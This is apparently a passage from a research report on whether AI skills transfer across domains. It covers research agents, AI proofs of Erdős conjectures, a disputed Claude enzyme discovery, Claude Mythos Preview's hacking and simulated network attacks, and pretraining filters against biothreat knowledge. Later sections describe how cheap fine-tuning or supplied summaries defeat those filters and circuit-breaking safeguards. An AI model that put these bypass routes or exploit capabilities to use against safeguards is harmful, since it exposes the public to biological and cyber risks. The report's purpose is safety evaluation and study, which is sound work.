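AlphaFold can't plan an experiment. It takes a sequence and outputs a shape, so a biologist can't ask it what to measure next. Its training rewarded it for matching known shapes, which never required it to choose between possible measurements or predict what its choice would change. The biologist can treat a predicted shape as a hypothesis, but she has to design the test herself. AlphaFold's reliability estimates help her a little in judging predictions, but only the kind that AlphaFold makes.

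AlphaFold shows that a system can produce an important scientific result without any shared skill of discovery. But people did the other stages, having posed the problem decades earlier, collected the data and set up a fair contest. The result is evidence that one stage can be separated from the rest, as Drexler's collection of limited services would require, but not that specialists could handle all five stages.

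### Research questions with unpublished answers

General models can at least attempt every stage of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two research questions to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each question came from a paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unexpected data.

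Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, money for graphics processors and full web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The persona paper got 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other got 1, a "strong reject".

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 researchers who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also said that the agents' hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas.

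The agents did much worse at designing tests and deciding what to do with the results. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tried them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too soon. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the table model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

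Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. When the persona agent compared its method with a rival method that had the same training budget, the result overturned its main claim, and the agent dropped the claim.

The agents could also get criticism from a separate AI referee, which saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to run different experiments. This suggests that a model can recognise weak research without being able to do better. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at spotting weak research.

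The researchers repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its agent program, Codex, to check whether one model or its software had caused the failures. It failed in nearly all the same ways. One shared failure was a poor sense of time and money. Both Opus agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own referee was still rejecting the papers. This may be a mild case of a problem Ngo had suggested, that agents trained on short projects might lack abilities that only long ones require.

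Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, but neither AI-written paper was close to acceptance.

Both questions were about machine learning, so the study can't show whether the same agents would have the same weaknesses in chemistry. Kirgis and colleagues list several earlier machine learning projects in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. Those agents also had to come up with ideas and test them, but they could see at once from the score whether an idea had worked. So the weaknesses of the agents in the newer study probably didn't come mainly from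 a lack of knowledge about machine learning.

### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a person can supply the question and a computer can check the answer, which leaves the model to find the argument. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company had not disclosed how many other problems its model had failed to solve, a number needed to calculate its success rate.

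*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom judged that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a proof assistant. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

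Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of the five, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2⁴. Erdős suspected that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier method had reduced the fraction to about 22%, and Astra proved that it can be made as small as anyone likes. Astra had also found a disproof in the original run, but it cost $405 and so did not count.

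Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. Trying again therefore helps with some problems, as it did for the small models that had 1,024 attempts at each question. It did not help with most problems, however, and Astra failed in all 172 further attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures.

The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the list, counts 17 solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The fixed-budget run, with its two solutions, is a fair comparison of five models but a poor estimate of what AI could do with more money or a newer model.

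The test gives little evidence about two of the five stages. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about OpenAI's earlier proofs, Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Bloom had done much of this when he chose the list. Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that finding problems is different from solving them, and is often the harder part of mathematical research. But the two overlap, because writing a long proof requires coming up with intermediate claims that are worth proving. A model that can do this already chooses small questions within the larger problem a person has given it.

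GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model that took both this test and the one on unpublished research, and it failed both. The two studies therefore can't show whether a model that becomes good at open math problems also becomes good at open-ended research.

### The enzyme claim

In a biology project, scientists gave an AI system a much vaguer question. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. They asked it to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

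According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked about 3,500 for further analysis and narrowed those to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for one of the enzymes. Claude counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work, and their first experiments indicate that cells copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody knows yet what the system does.

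People chose the family of enzymes and ran the physical tests, while the agents decided which examples to pursue and identified what was odd about them. The agents' work was closer to choosing a question than anything in the mathematics test.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already found the same system. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his claim that he discovered the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. The group had not published this, but Mestre had used Claude heavily in his research. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says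 Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

Mestre accepts that he has no proof that Claude used any of this. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered Claude towards them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic acknowledged earlier work on the enzyme itself and claimed only to have recognised the pattern of repeats beside it.

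Who found the repeats first matters for scientific credit, but not much for judging Claude's ability. If the agents found them independently, the result is as good a sign of ability as it would be if nobody had seen them before. But if Mestre's drafts were in the training data, the agents may only have recognised something familiar, and if Anthropic's scientists guided the search, the agents didn't really choose the lead. A group with unpublished results that it had never shared with an AI company could help test this with a version of Kirgis and colleagues' method, by setting a similar search and seeing whether the agents find the same thing.

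Even if Claude made the discovery independently, it would have had a famous example to follow. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind today's best-known gene-editing tools, as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA, and Claude must have read about this many times. Noticing repeats beside another enzyme is therefore fairly near transfer. Finding an unfamiliar kind of clue would be better evidence of a general skill.

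### Who does the laboratory work

Some laboratories can make and test large numbers of molecules automatically, so people can easily credit a model with work that the equipment did. Adaptyv Bio, a protein-testing company, describes AI-driven biology as three layers: a general model that interprets the goal and plans the campaign, specialist models that predict or design protein structures, and an automated laboratory that makes and measures the proteins.

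In a recent Anthropic project, Claude designed proteins meant to stick to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, though the figures are Anthropic's own. The result is a good sign that Claude could choose promising designs, but the laboratories did the physical work, so it isn't evidence that Claude could handle liquids or repair a machine.

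When a general model such as Claude uses specialist design tools, it is also hard to tell how much the model itself contributed to the choice of designs. To find out, a researcher could give the same tools and the same number of laboratory tests to a simple program that tries designs in a fixed order. Any advantage Claude had over this program would come from its planning. A harder test would include a problem that mathematicians using Lean never face, such as a contaminated sample, to see whether the model mistakes a failed experiment for evidence against its hypothesis.

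People carried out all the laboratory experiments in the enzyme project, so it provides no evidence about whether AI can run a laboratory either. The Insider reports that Anthropic is also studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement.

### Training on one science and testing on another

Claude models have contributed to mathematics, protein design and the analysis of DNA. As with GPT-3, their training covered all of these subjects, so this range alone is not evidence of transfer.

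*Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to measure transfer between sciences. One model is trained on science A and then on science B, another is trained only on B with the same total computing power, and the two are compared on B. This test counts the computing power used to learn A, so it is stricter than the usual measure of savings.

Ho reports that small and medium-sized tests of this sort have already worked for models of fluids. Training on simulations of oceans or biological fluids improved performance in aerodynamics and astrophysics. The fluids in these fields obey many of the same physical laws, so the result fits Yudkowsky's idea that distant tasks can have hidden parts in common. However, these models predict how a fluid will behave, as AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, and don't decide which fluid to study or what experiment to run. Ho says that a general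 scientific model still doesn't exist, and that there is no good measure of how much knowledge transfers between disciplines.

### Which stages carry over

General models can now form hypotheses and do the computer work of research in more than one field. Agents produced sensible ideas about personas, proofs and enzymes, and they could write and repair the software they needed. They are less consistent at designing tests, the part of science that Yudkowsky thought made it so different from mathematics. Opus 4.8 could set up a fair comparison with a rival method, but it repeatedly drew large conclusions from small experiments.

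People still chose the main question in every case, although the enzyme agents had a lot of freedom in how they investigated theirs. The models could often spot flaws in a result but did not reliably change the plan in response. This weakness appeared in two models from different companies, so it may reflect a general gap in how developers train agents.

The clearest successes are mostly in areas where something other than the model can definitively check the result. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* likewise observes that most AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. There are several possible reasons. Developers can use automatic checks in RL, so models get more practice at such tasks. An agent can also make many attempts and discard the failures. Successes in these areas are also easier to notice, whereas biologists may argue for years about what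 a new enzyme does.

The protein designs suggest the check can be slow, since a laboratory had to make and measure each one. But a reliable check isn't enough by itself, or Astra would have solved more of the Erdős problems.

The weak stages matter less for misuse than for science. A scientist needs a question worth asking and a new result, but someone who wants to cause harm may already know what result they want, and it does not have to be new. If they can also tell when it has been achieved, they need the system only for the stages in between, which include the ones that general models do best.

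## Hacking skill in a general model, Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it had decided not to release to the public, mainly because it was so good at hacking. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. The model could often write working programs to exploit such flaws. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

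Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of whether useful training can produce a dangerous capability as a by-product, because of how Anthropic says the model gained its hacking skill. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Anthropic wrote. It said they resulted from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements had made the model better at fixing flaws.

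The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the model read about security or practised on programming tasks that involved it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further than the announcement and reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) is closer to Anthropic's wording, and says the skills came along "somewhat incidentally" while the company made its model smarter and better at coding.

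### How much of hacking is ordinary programming

A model that has learned to repair software has already practised most of the skills needed to find security flaws. Suppose a shop's website charges the wrong postage on some orders. The programmer who has to fix it may never have seen the code before. She reads it, works out what it will do with different orders, guesses which kind goes wrong, and places a test order to find out. Her first few guesses will probably be wrong, so she has to keep trying. Someone looking for a security flaw follows the same steps. The main difference is that they are looking for a way to make the program do what its developers meant to prevent.

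But finding a flaw is only part of hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes it from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a way of doing something unauthorised. The programmer is done once she has found and corrected the postage error, but an attacker has to work out how to use it, which few ordinary programming jobs involve. If hacking were just debugging, we would expect Mythos Preview to have improved most at finding flaws.

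The public evidence suggests the opposite. Epoch AI found that the model was clearly much better at developing exploits, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

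This means the similarity between hacking and debugging can't explain the whole result, but it doesn't refute the by-product explanation. Earlier models may have been so good at finding flaws that little room for improvement remained, and developing an exploit takes long chains of reasoning, an ability Anthropic says it improved.

### The simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best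 model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, including the first version. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the newer version in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

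These networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The tests may still understate the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

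How large the improvement looks depends on the test:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym, 1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| AISI's simulated attack, average steps completed (early version of Mythos Preview) | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| AISI's simulated attack, attempts that finished (early version of Mythos Preview) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
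| Exploit a known flaw within two hours (ExploitGym, 898 tasks) | 15 tasks | 157 tasks |

The CyberGym scores are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would make that gain smaller still. The last row is from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic and ran these two models themselves, though researchers at several universities developed the benchmark. Mythos Preview looks moderately better on CyberGym but ten times better on ExploitGym.

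### Did hacking improve faster than everything else?

If hacking skill only follows general ability, the two should grow together. AISI tracks hacking skill with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded both trends.

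Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen at about its usual rate, so hacking skill appears to have outpaced general ability, which the by-product explanation doesn't predict.

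That comparison is not quite fair, because the general index follows the best models from all companies over several years, and a steady long-run trend can include a model that was well ahead when it came out. It is better to compare against the general ability of Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and found that its models' general ability also rose unusually fast with Mythos Preview. The recent rate of improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model Anthropic treated as the turning point.

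So both hacking and general ability jumped with this model, which resolves much of the apparent conflict. We still can't tell whether they jumped by the same amount. The indexes use different tests and scales, and Anthropic's figure is very uncertain because few of its benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview. If some of the internal benchmarks test security, part of the rise in "general" ability would also reflect better hacking.

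AISI avoids some of these problems with a narrower comparison. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons for software engineering, and AISI calculates from METR's results that these have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is close to the 4.7 months for hacking before Mythos Preview, as the by-product explanation predicts. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the software engineering figure only to 4 months, but one more model can't change a long trend by much. AISI's tests also can't show how far hacking has moved ahead, because they include only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

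### Small improvements and sudden success

One possible reason for the jump is that errors add up over a long attack, as they do over a robot's long jobs. Suppose for simplicity that all 32 steps are equally hard, that the model succeeds at each with probability p, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. Then

chance of finishing = p³²

average steps completed = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

An average of 16 steps, like Opus 4.6's, corresponds to a p of about 95.3%, and an average of 22, like the early Mythos Preview's, corresponds to about 97.6%. This increase of just over two percentage points per step raises the chance of finishing from about 21% to 46%. Both models actually finished less often than that, Opus 4.6 in none of its attempts and the early Mythos Preview in three out of ten, perhaps because some steps are much harder than others.

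Thresholds of this kind would make the by-product explanation easier to believe, because steady general improvement could then produce a sudden dangerous skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues describe something similar in a second benchmark, which awards points for partial progress towards an exploit. Every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past a later "capability cliff". It achieved the most serious outcome for 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model achieved it for any of them in the same test setup.

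Thresholds probably don't fully explain the seven-month lead. Epoch AI's method of combining benchmarks estimates how steeply scores rise on each one, so it can allow for tests on which success comes suddenly. Steepness alone should therefore not produce the lead. But the estimate is only good if many models have scored in the middle of the range, and most models have scored close to zero on the newest and hardest tests.

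### What the model may have learned about security

Some of Mythos Preview's hacking skill may also come from security material in its training data. Anthropic describes that data only broadly, as a mixture of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. The public internet contains much writing about software flaws. If the model learned hacking from this writing, its skill is partly ordinary learning about the subject rather than transfer from harmless programming. The same problem arises with π0.7's air fryer task, because its training data included similar recordings.

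This could explain why the model can hack at all, but it doesn't explain the sudden improvement well. Earlier Claude models were presumably trained on much of the same internet text. Unless Anthropic added a lot of security material for Mythos Preview, something else must have caused the improvement, such as the model's greater ability to use what it learned from that text.

Some of the training may also have been closer to hacking than Anthropic's statement suggests. The company attributes the rise in general ability to specific advances by its human researchers. It has described these advances to outside reviewers but not to the public, so the public can't check whether they involved security. A developer might, for example, reward a model for fixing software bugs, many of them security flaws, without regarding this as training it to hack.

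Some evidence counts against narrow security training as the source of Mythos Preview's hacking skill. The model improved on all three of the quite different classes of software in ExploitGym. Its gains also extended beyond security. In a test by outside researchers, it rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 found two. 80,000 Hours reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was seeing similar results with its own coding model. Similar results at a second company would make it more plausible that hacking skill is a by-product of improving models at coding, but OpenAI could also have trained its model on security.

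A large part of the model's hacking skill probably came from general improvement. The claim that nobody set out to make the model good at hacking relies on Anthropic's word. No published result directly supports the stronger claim that the model would hack just as well if it had learned nothing about security.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could train three copies of a large model with the same amount of data and computing power. One would get the usual training. Another would get other programming material in place of security material at every stage. The last would keep the security material but swap most of its programming practice for something unrelated, such as chemistry. If hacking is a by-product of programming skill, the copy without security material should hack nearly as well as the ordinary one, and the copy with little programming practice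 should do much worse. If the skill depends mainly on security knowledge, the results should be reversed.

The developer should then fine-tune the copy trained without security material on small amounts of that material and measure how quickly it catches up. This would show the savings, which matter as much as the first result because a model that can learn to hack in an afternoon is not much safer than one that already can.

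The data would be hard to separate because many fixes for ordinary bugs also close security holes. If the developer removed all of these fixes, the copy would also lose a lot of normal programming practice and might hack badly for that reason. If the developer removed only texts that mention security, many relevant examples would remain. Running the experiment both ways would at least give a range of estimates.

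Anthropic could run an easier check using versions of the model it saved during training. Epoch AI notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and that the version partners received in April was much stronger. Anthropic could plot hacking skill against ordinary programming skill for all the versions in between. If the two rose together across these versions, that would fit the by-product explanation. If hacking jumped after one particular stage while programming hardly changed, Anthropic could look for the cause in that stage.

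### Testing one domain at a time

A model can do as much damage whether or not its hacking skill was a by-product, so the skill's origin doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to release the model. It matters for deciding what to test and whether leaving something out of the training would help. If the by-product explanation is even partly right, a developer can't work out which dangers to test for from a list of what it trained the model to do.

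A developer also cannot rely entirely on a list of dangers drawn up beforehand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, sets thresholds in areas such as biological weapons and automated research. Anthropic states that these rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. It decided to do so separately, after its own tests showed how well the model could hack. A company with the same written rules and less interest in security could have released the model.

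However, a large gain in one dangerous domain does not imply an equal gain in the others. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached its threshold for helping people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, because the model was still weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. It did worse than two earlier Claude models on one of the biology tests. In the machine-learning test, Mythos Preview also judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, much as Opus 4.8 did when it tried to answer unpublished research questions.

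A likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a hacking attempt or a formal proof within seconds, but can't check a plan for a biology experiment. Improvements in coding might therefore spread first to other work that a computer can check. It would make sense for developers to look there for the next unexpected skill, but they would still need to test the other domains directly.

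The history of Mythos Preview also suggests that developers need to repeat tests after each substantial round of training, even in domains the training did not cover. Its ability changed so much between versions that one version's results were a poor guide to the next. The tests also need to get harder. Mythos Preview solved every problem Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a standard set of security challenges, in every attempt, so its score does not show how far its ability exceeds the test.

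Restricting what a model can do is harder when the dangerous and useful skills have so much in common. Anthropic argues that a model able to understand and change complex software will also be able to find its flaws, and the partners wanted the model for that purpose. A version unable to hack might be much worse at repairing software. Anthropic therefore kept the ability, limited who could use the model, and set up automatic monitoring for uses such as writing computer worms. It plans to block such uses in later models on general release. These measures don't change the model's abilities, so they protect people only while Anthropic controls access to it.

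## Removing dangerous biology knowledge, and using it at the bench

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, anyone can download the model, retrain it and use it with nobody watching. The safest approach for such a model would be to keep it from ever learning the dangerous skill. Several research groups have tried this in biology by removing text on dangerous subjects from the data before pretraining. Their experiments also show how much a model can learn about a subject from the rest of its training data.

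But a language model can't do laboratory work itself, so the danger in biology comes mostly from the people it advises. One large trial has tested whether its advice makes a beginner competent in a laboratory.

### Filtering text before pretraining

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Using a list of terms typical of scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats, they flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored those it classed as harmless. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, so any difference between them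 came from the subject matter.

O'Brien and colleagues used questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. The test is flawed because always picking the longest of the four choices gets 46% right, while guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

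The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, though not as much as the best methods of suppressing knowledge after training did. Scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

Even the improved test doesn't measure knowledge alone. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false documents about the same subjects, hoping to confuse them. Scores often went up, though the false documents can't have taught the models the right answers. The researchers suspect that practice with biological language helped the models use clues in the questions.

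Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on prose, programming, mathematics and ordinary science did not drop significantly.

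The two results aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that left ordinary science intact. Their unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject.

### Larger models lose more

The 2026 experiments on language models suggest that filtering harms larger models more than smaller ones. If a model could make up for missing text with general skill, filtering should harm larger models less, because they have more general skill. The experiments used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, but in a range of sizes.

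Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because the largest models they could train had 1.8 billion parameters and were too weak for tests of real dangerous capabilities. They tried removing whole documents, and they also tried removing individual medical words because models can learn from short fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

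When Rathi and Radford removed individual words from the training data, the largest model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, but its scores on biology and other sciences did not drop noticeably. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents instead. Both gaps in computing power grew with model size. Even a huge gap can correspond to a moderate difference in how well models predict text, because extra training brings smaller and smaller gains.

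Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using subjects that included virology. They also tried an alternative to filtering, in which they steered much of what the model learned from virology papers into a small add-on module during training, and used separate modules for other subjects. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. So a network can store much of its virology knowledge separately, at least if its developers train it to.

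How much carries over depends on the subject. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues left all the stories about deadlines out of the training data. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. This makes sense because a story about a deadline is mostly like any other story. Medical text contains far more that a model can't learn from other kinds of writing.

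### Proteins the model has never seen

Specialist protein models provide a more direct test of whether skill with harmless proteins carries over to dangerous ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers compared these predictions with laboratory measurements.

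When the training data included viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Without them, it was 0.071 higher, so about 36% of the benefit of a larger model remained (plausible range 13% to 60%). For other proteins, 99% remained. The 36% may slightly overstate the transfer, because the training data still included non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

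Filtering harmed predictions of whether a viral protein stays stable less than predictions of how well it does its job for the virus, presumably because stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. These results are good evidence for the mixed view of transfer, but only for prediction, since these models, like AlphaFold, don't plan experiments.

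### Putting the knowledge back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. The fine-tuning used at most about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training, and cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Someone who already has the missing data can evidently undo this filter cheaply. The study doesn't measure how much fine-tuning the original training saved, because nobody trained a model on viral proteins alone for comparison.

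Filtering holds up better in language models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. A few hundred steps can usually undo those safeguards.

Circuit breaking, one of the best safeguards added after training, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes text on a dangerous subject. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, because the model still had the dangerous knowledge. The same fine-tuning restored no dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, which had never learned most of it.

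O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 if the person already had suitable text. Obtaining that text is the main obstacle, because the documents and test questions O'Brien and colleagues used cost their creators over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would require more expertise to collect.

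A newer method, which produces negative transfer on purpose, may make relearning harder still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on filtered text, regularly alternating this with training that made it worse at predicting medical text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only on filtered text. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in, so it is unknown whether the method would work as well for a dangerous subject in a much larger model.

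### Facts and the ability to use them

Filtering can also be bypassed without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right summary, which shows they could use facts they lacked. Circuit breaking made models bad at using the summaries, so it complements filtering, but combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence the researchers tried.

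This suggests that a developer can withhold facts from a model without removing its general ability to reason with facts. That is probably right, but the experiment supports only a modest version of the claim. The researchers designed the questions so that a person with no expertise could answer them easily after reading the summary. The results show that the filtered models could read, but not that they could plan a project from a set of papers.

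A strong model might be able to work out some of the missing facts for itself, because some facts follow from others. If it knows enough chemistry, it might infer that two substances react even if it has never read that they do. Other facts usually have to be measured. Reasoning alone is unlikely to give the exact temperature at which a particular enzyme works best, although a good scientist could plan an experiment to find out. Filtering should work better against facts that have to be measured, at least until the model or its user can run the experiment.

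None of the filtering experiments tests this properly, because their models were poor at reasoning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes the filters. It also cites research suggesting that language models can piece together knowledge from hints scattered across their training text. Larger models lose more from filtering, which is some evidence against this happening on a large scale, but that finding comes from tests of prediction and recall.

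A model that can't work out a fact may still be able to find it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a tool adds little danger, because a person could run the same search without the model. That is true of finding a document, but less true of understanding it, which a beginner might need help with.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit research group Active Site, tested how useful that help is in practice. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a real laboratory on tasks that model how scientists produce a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

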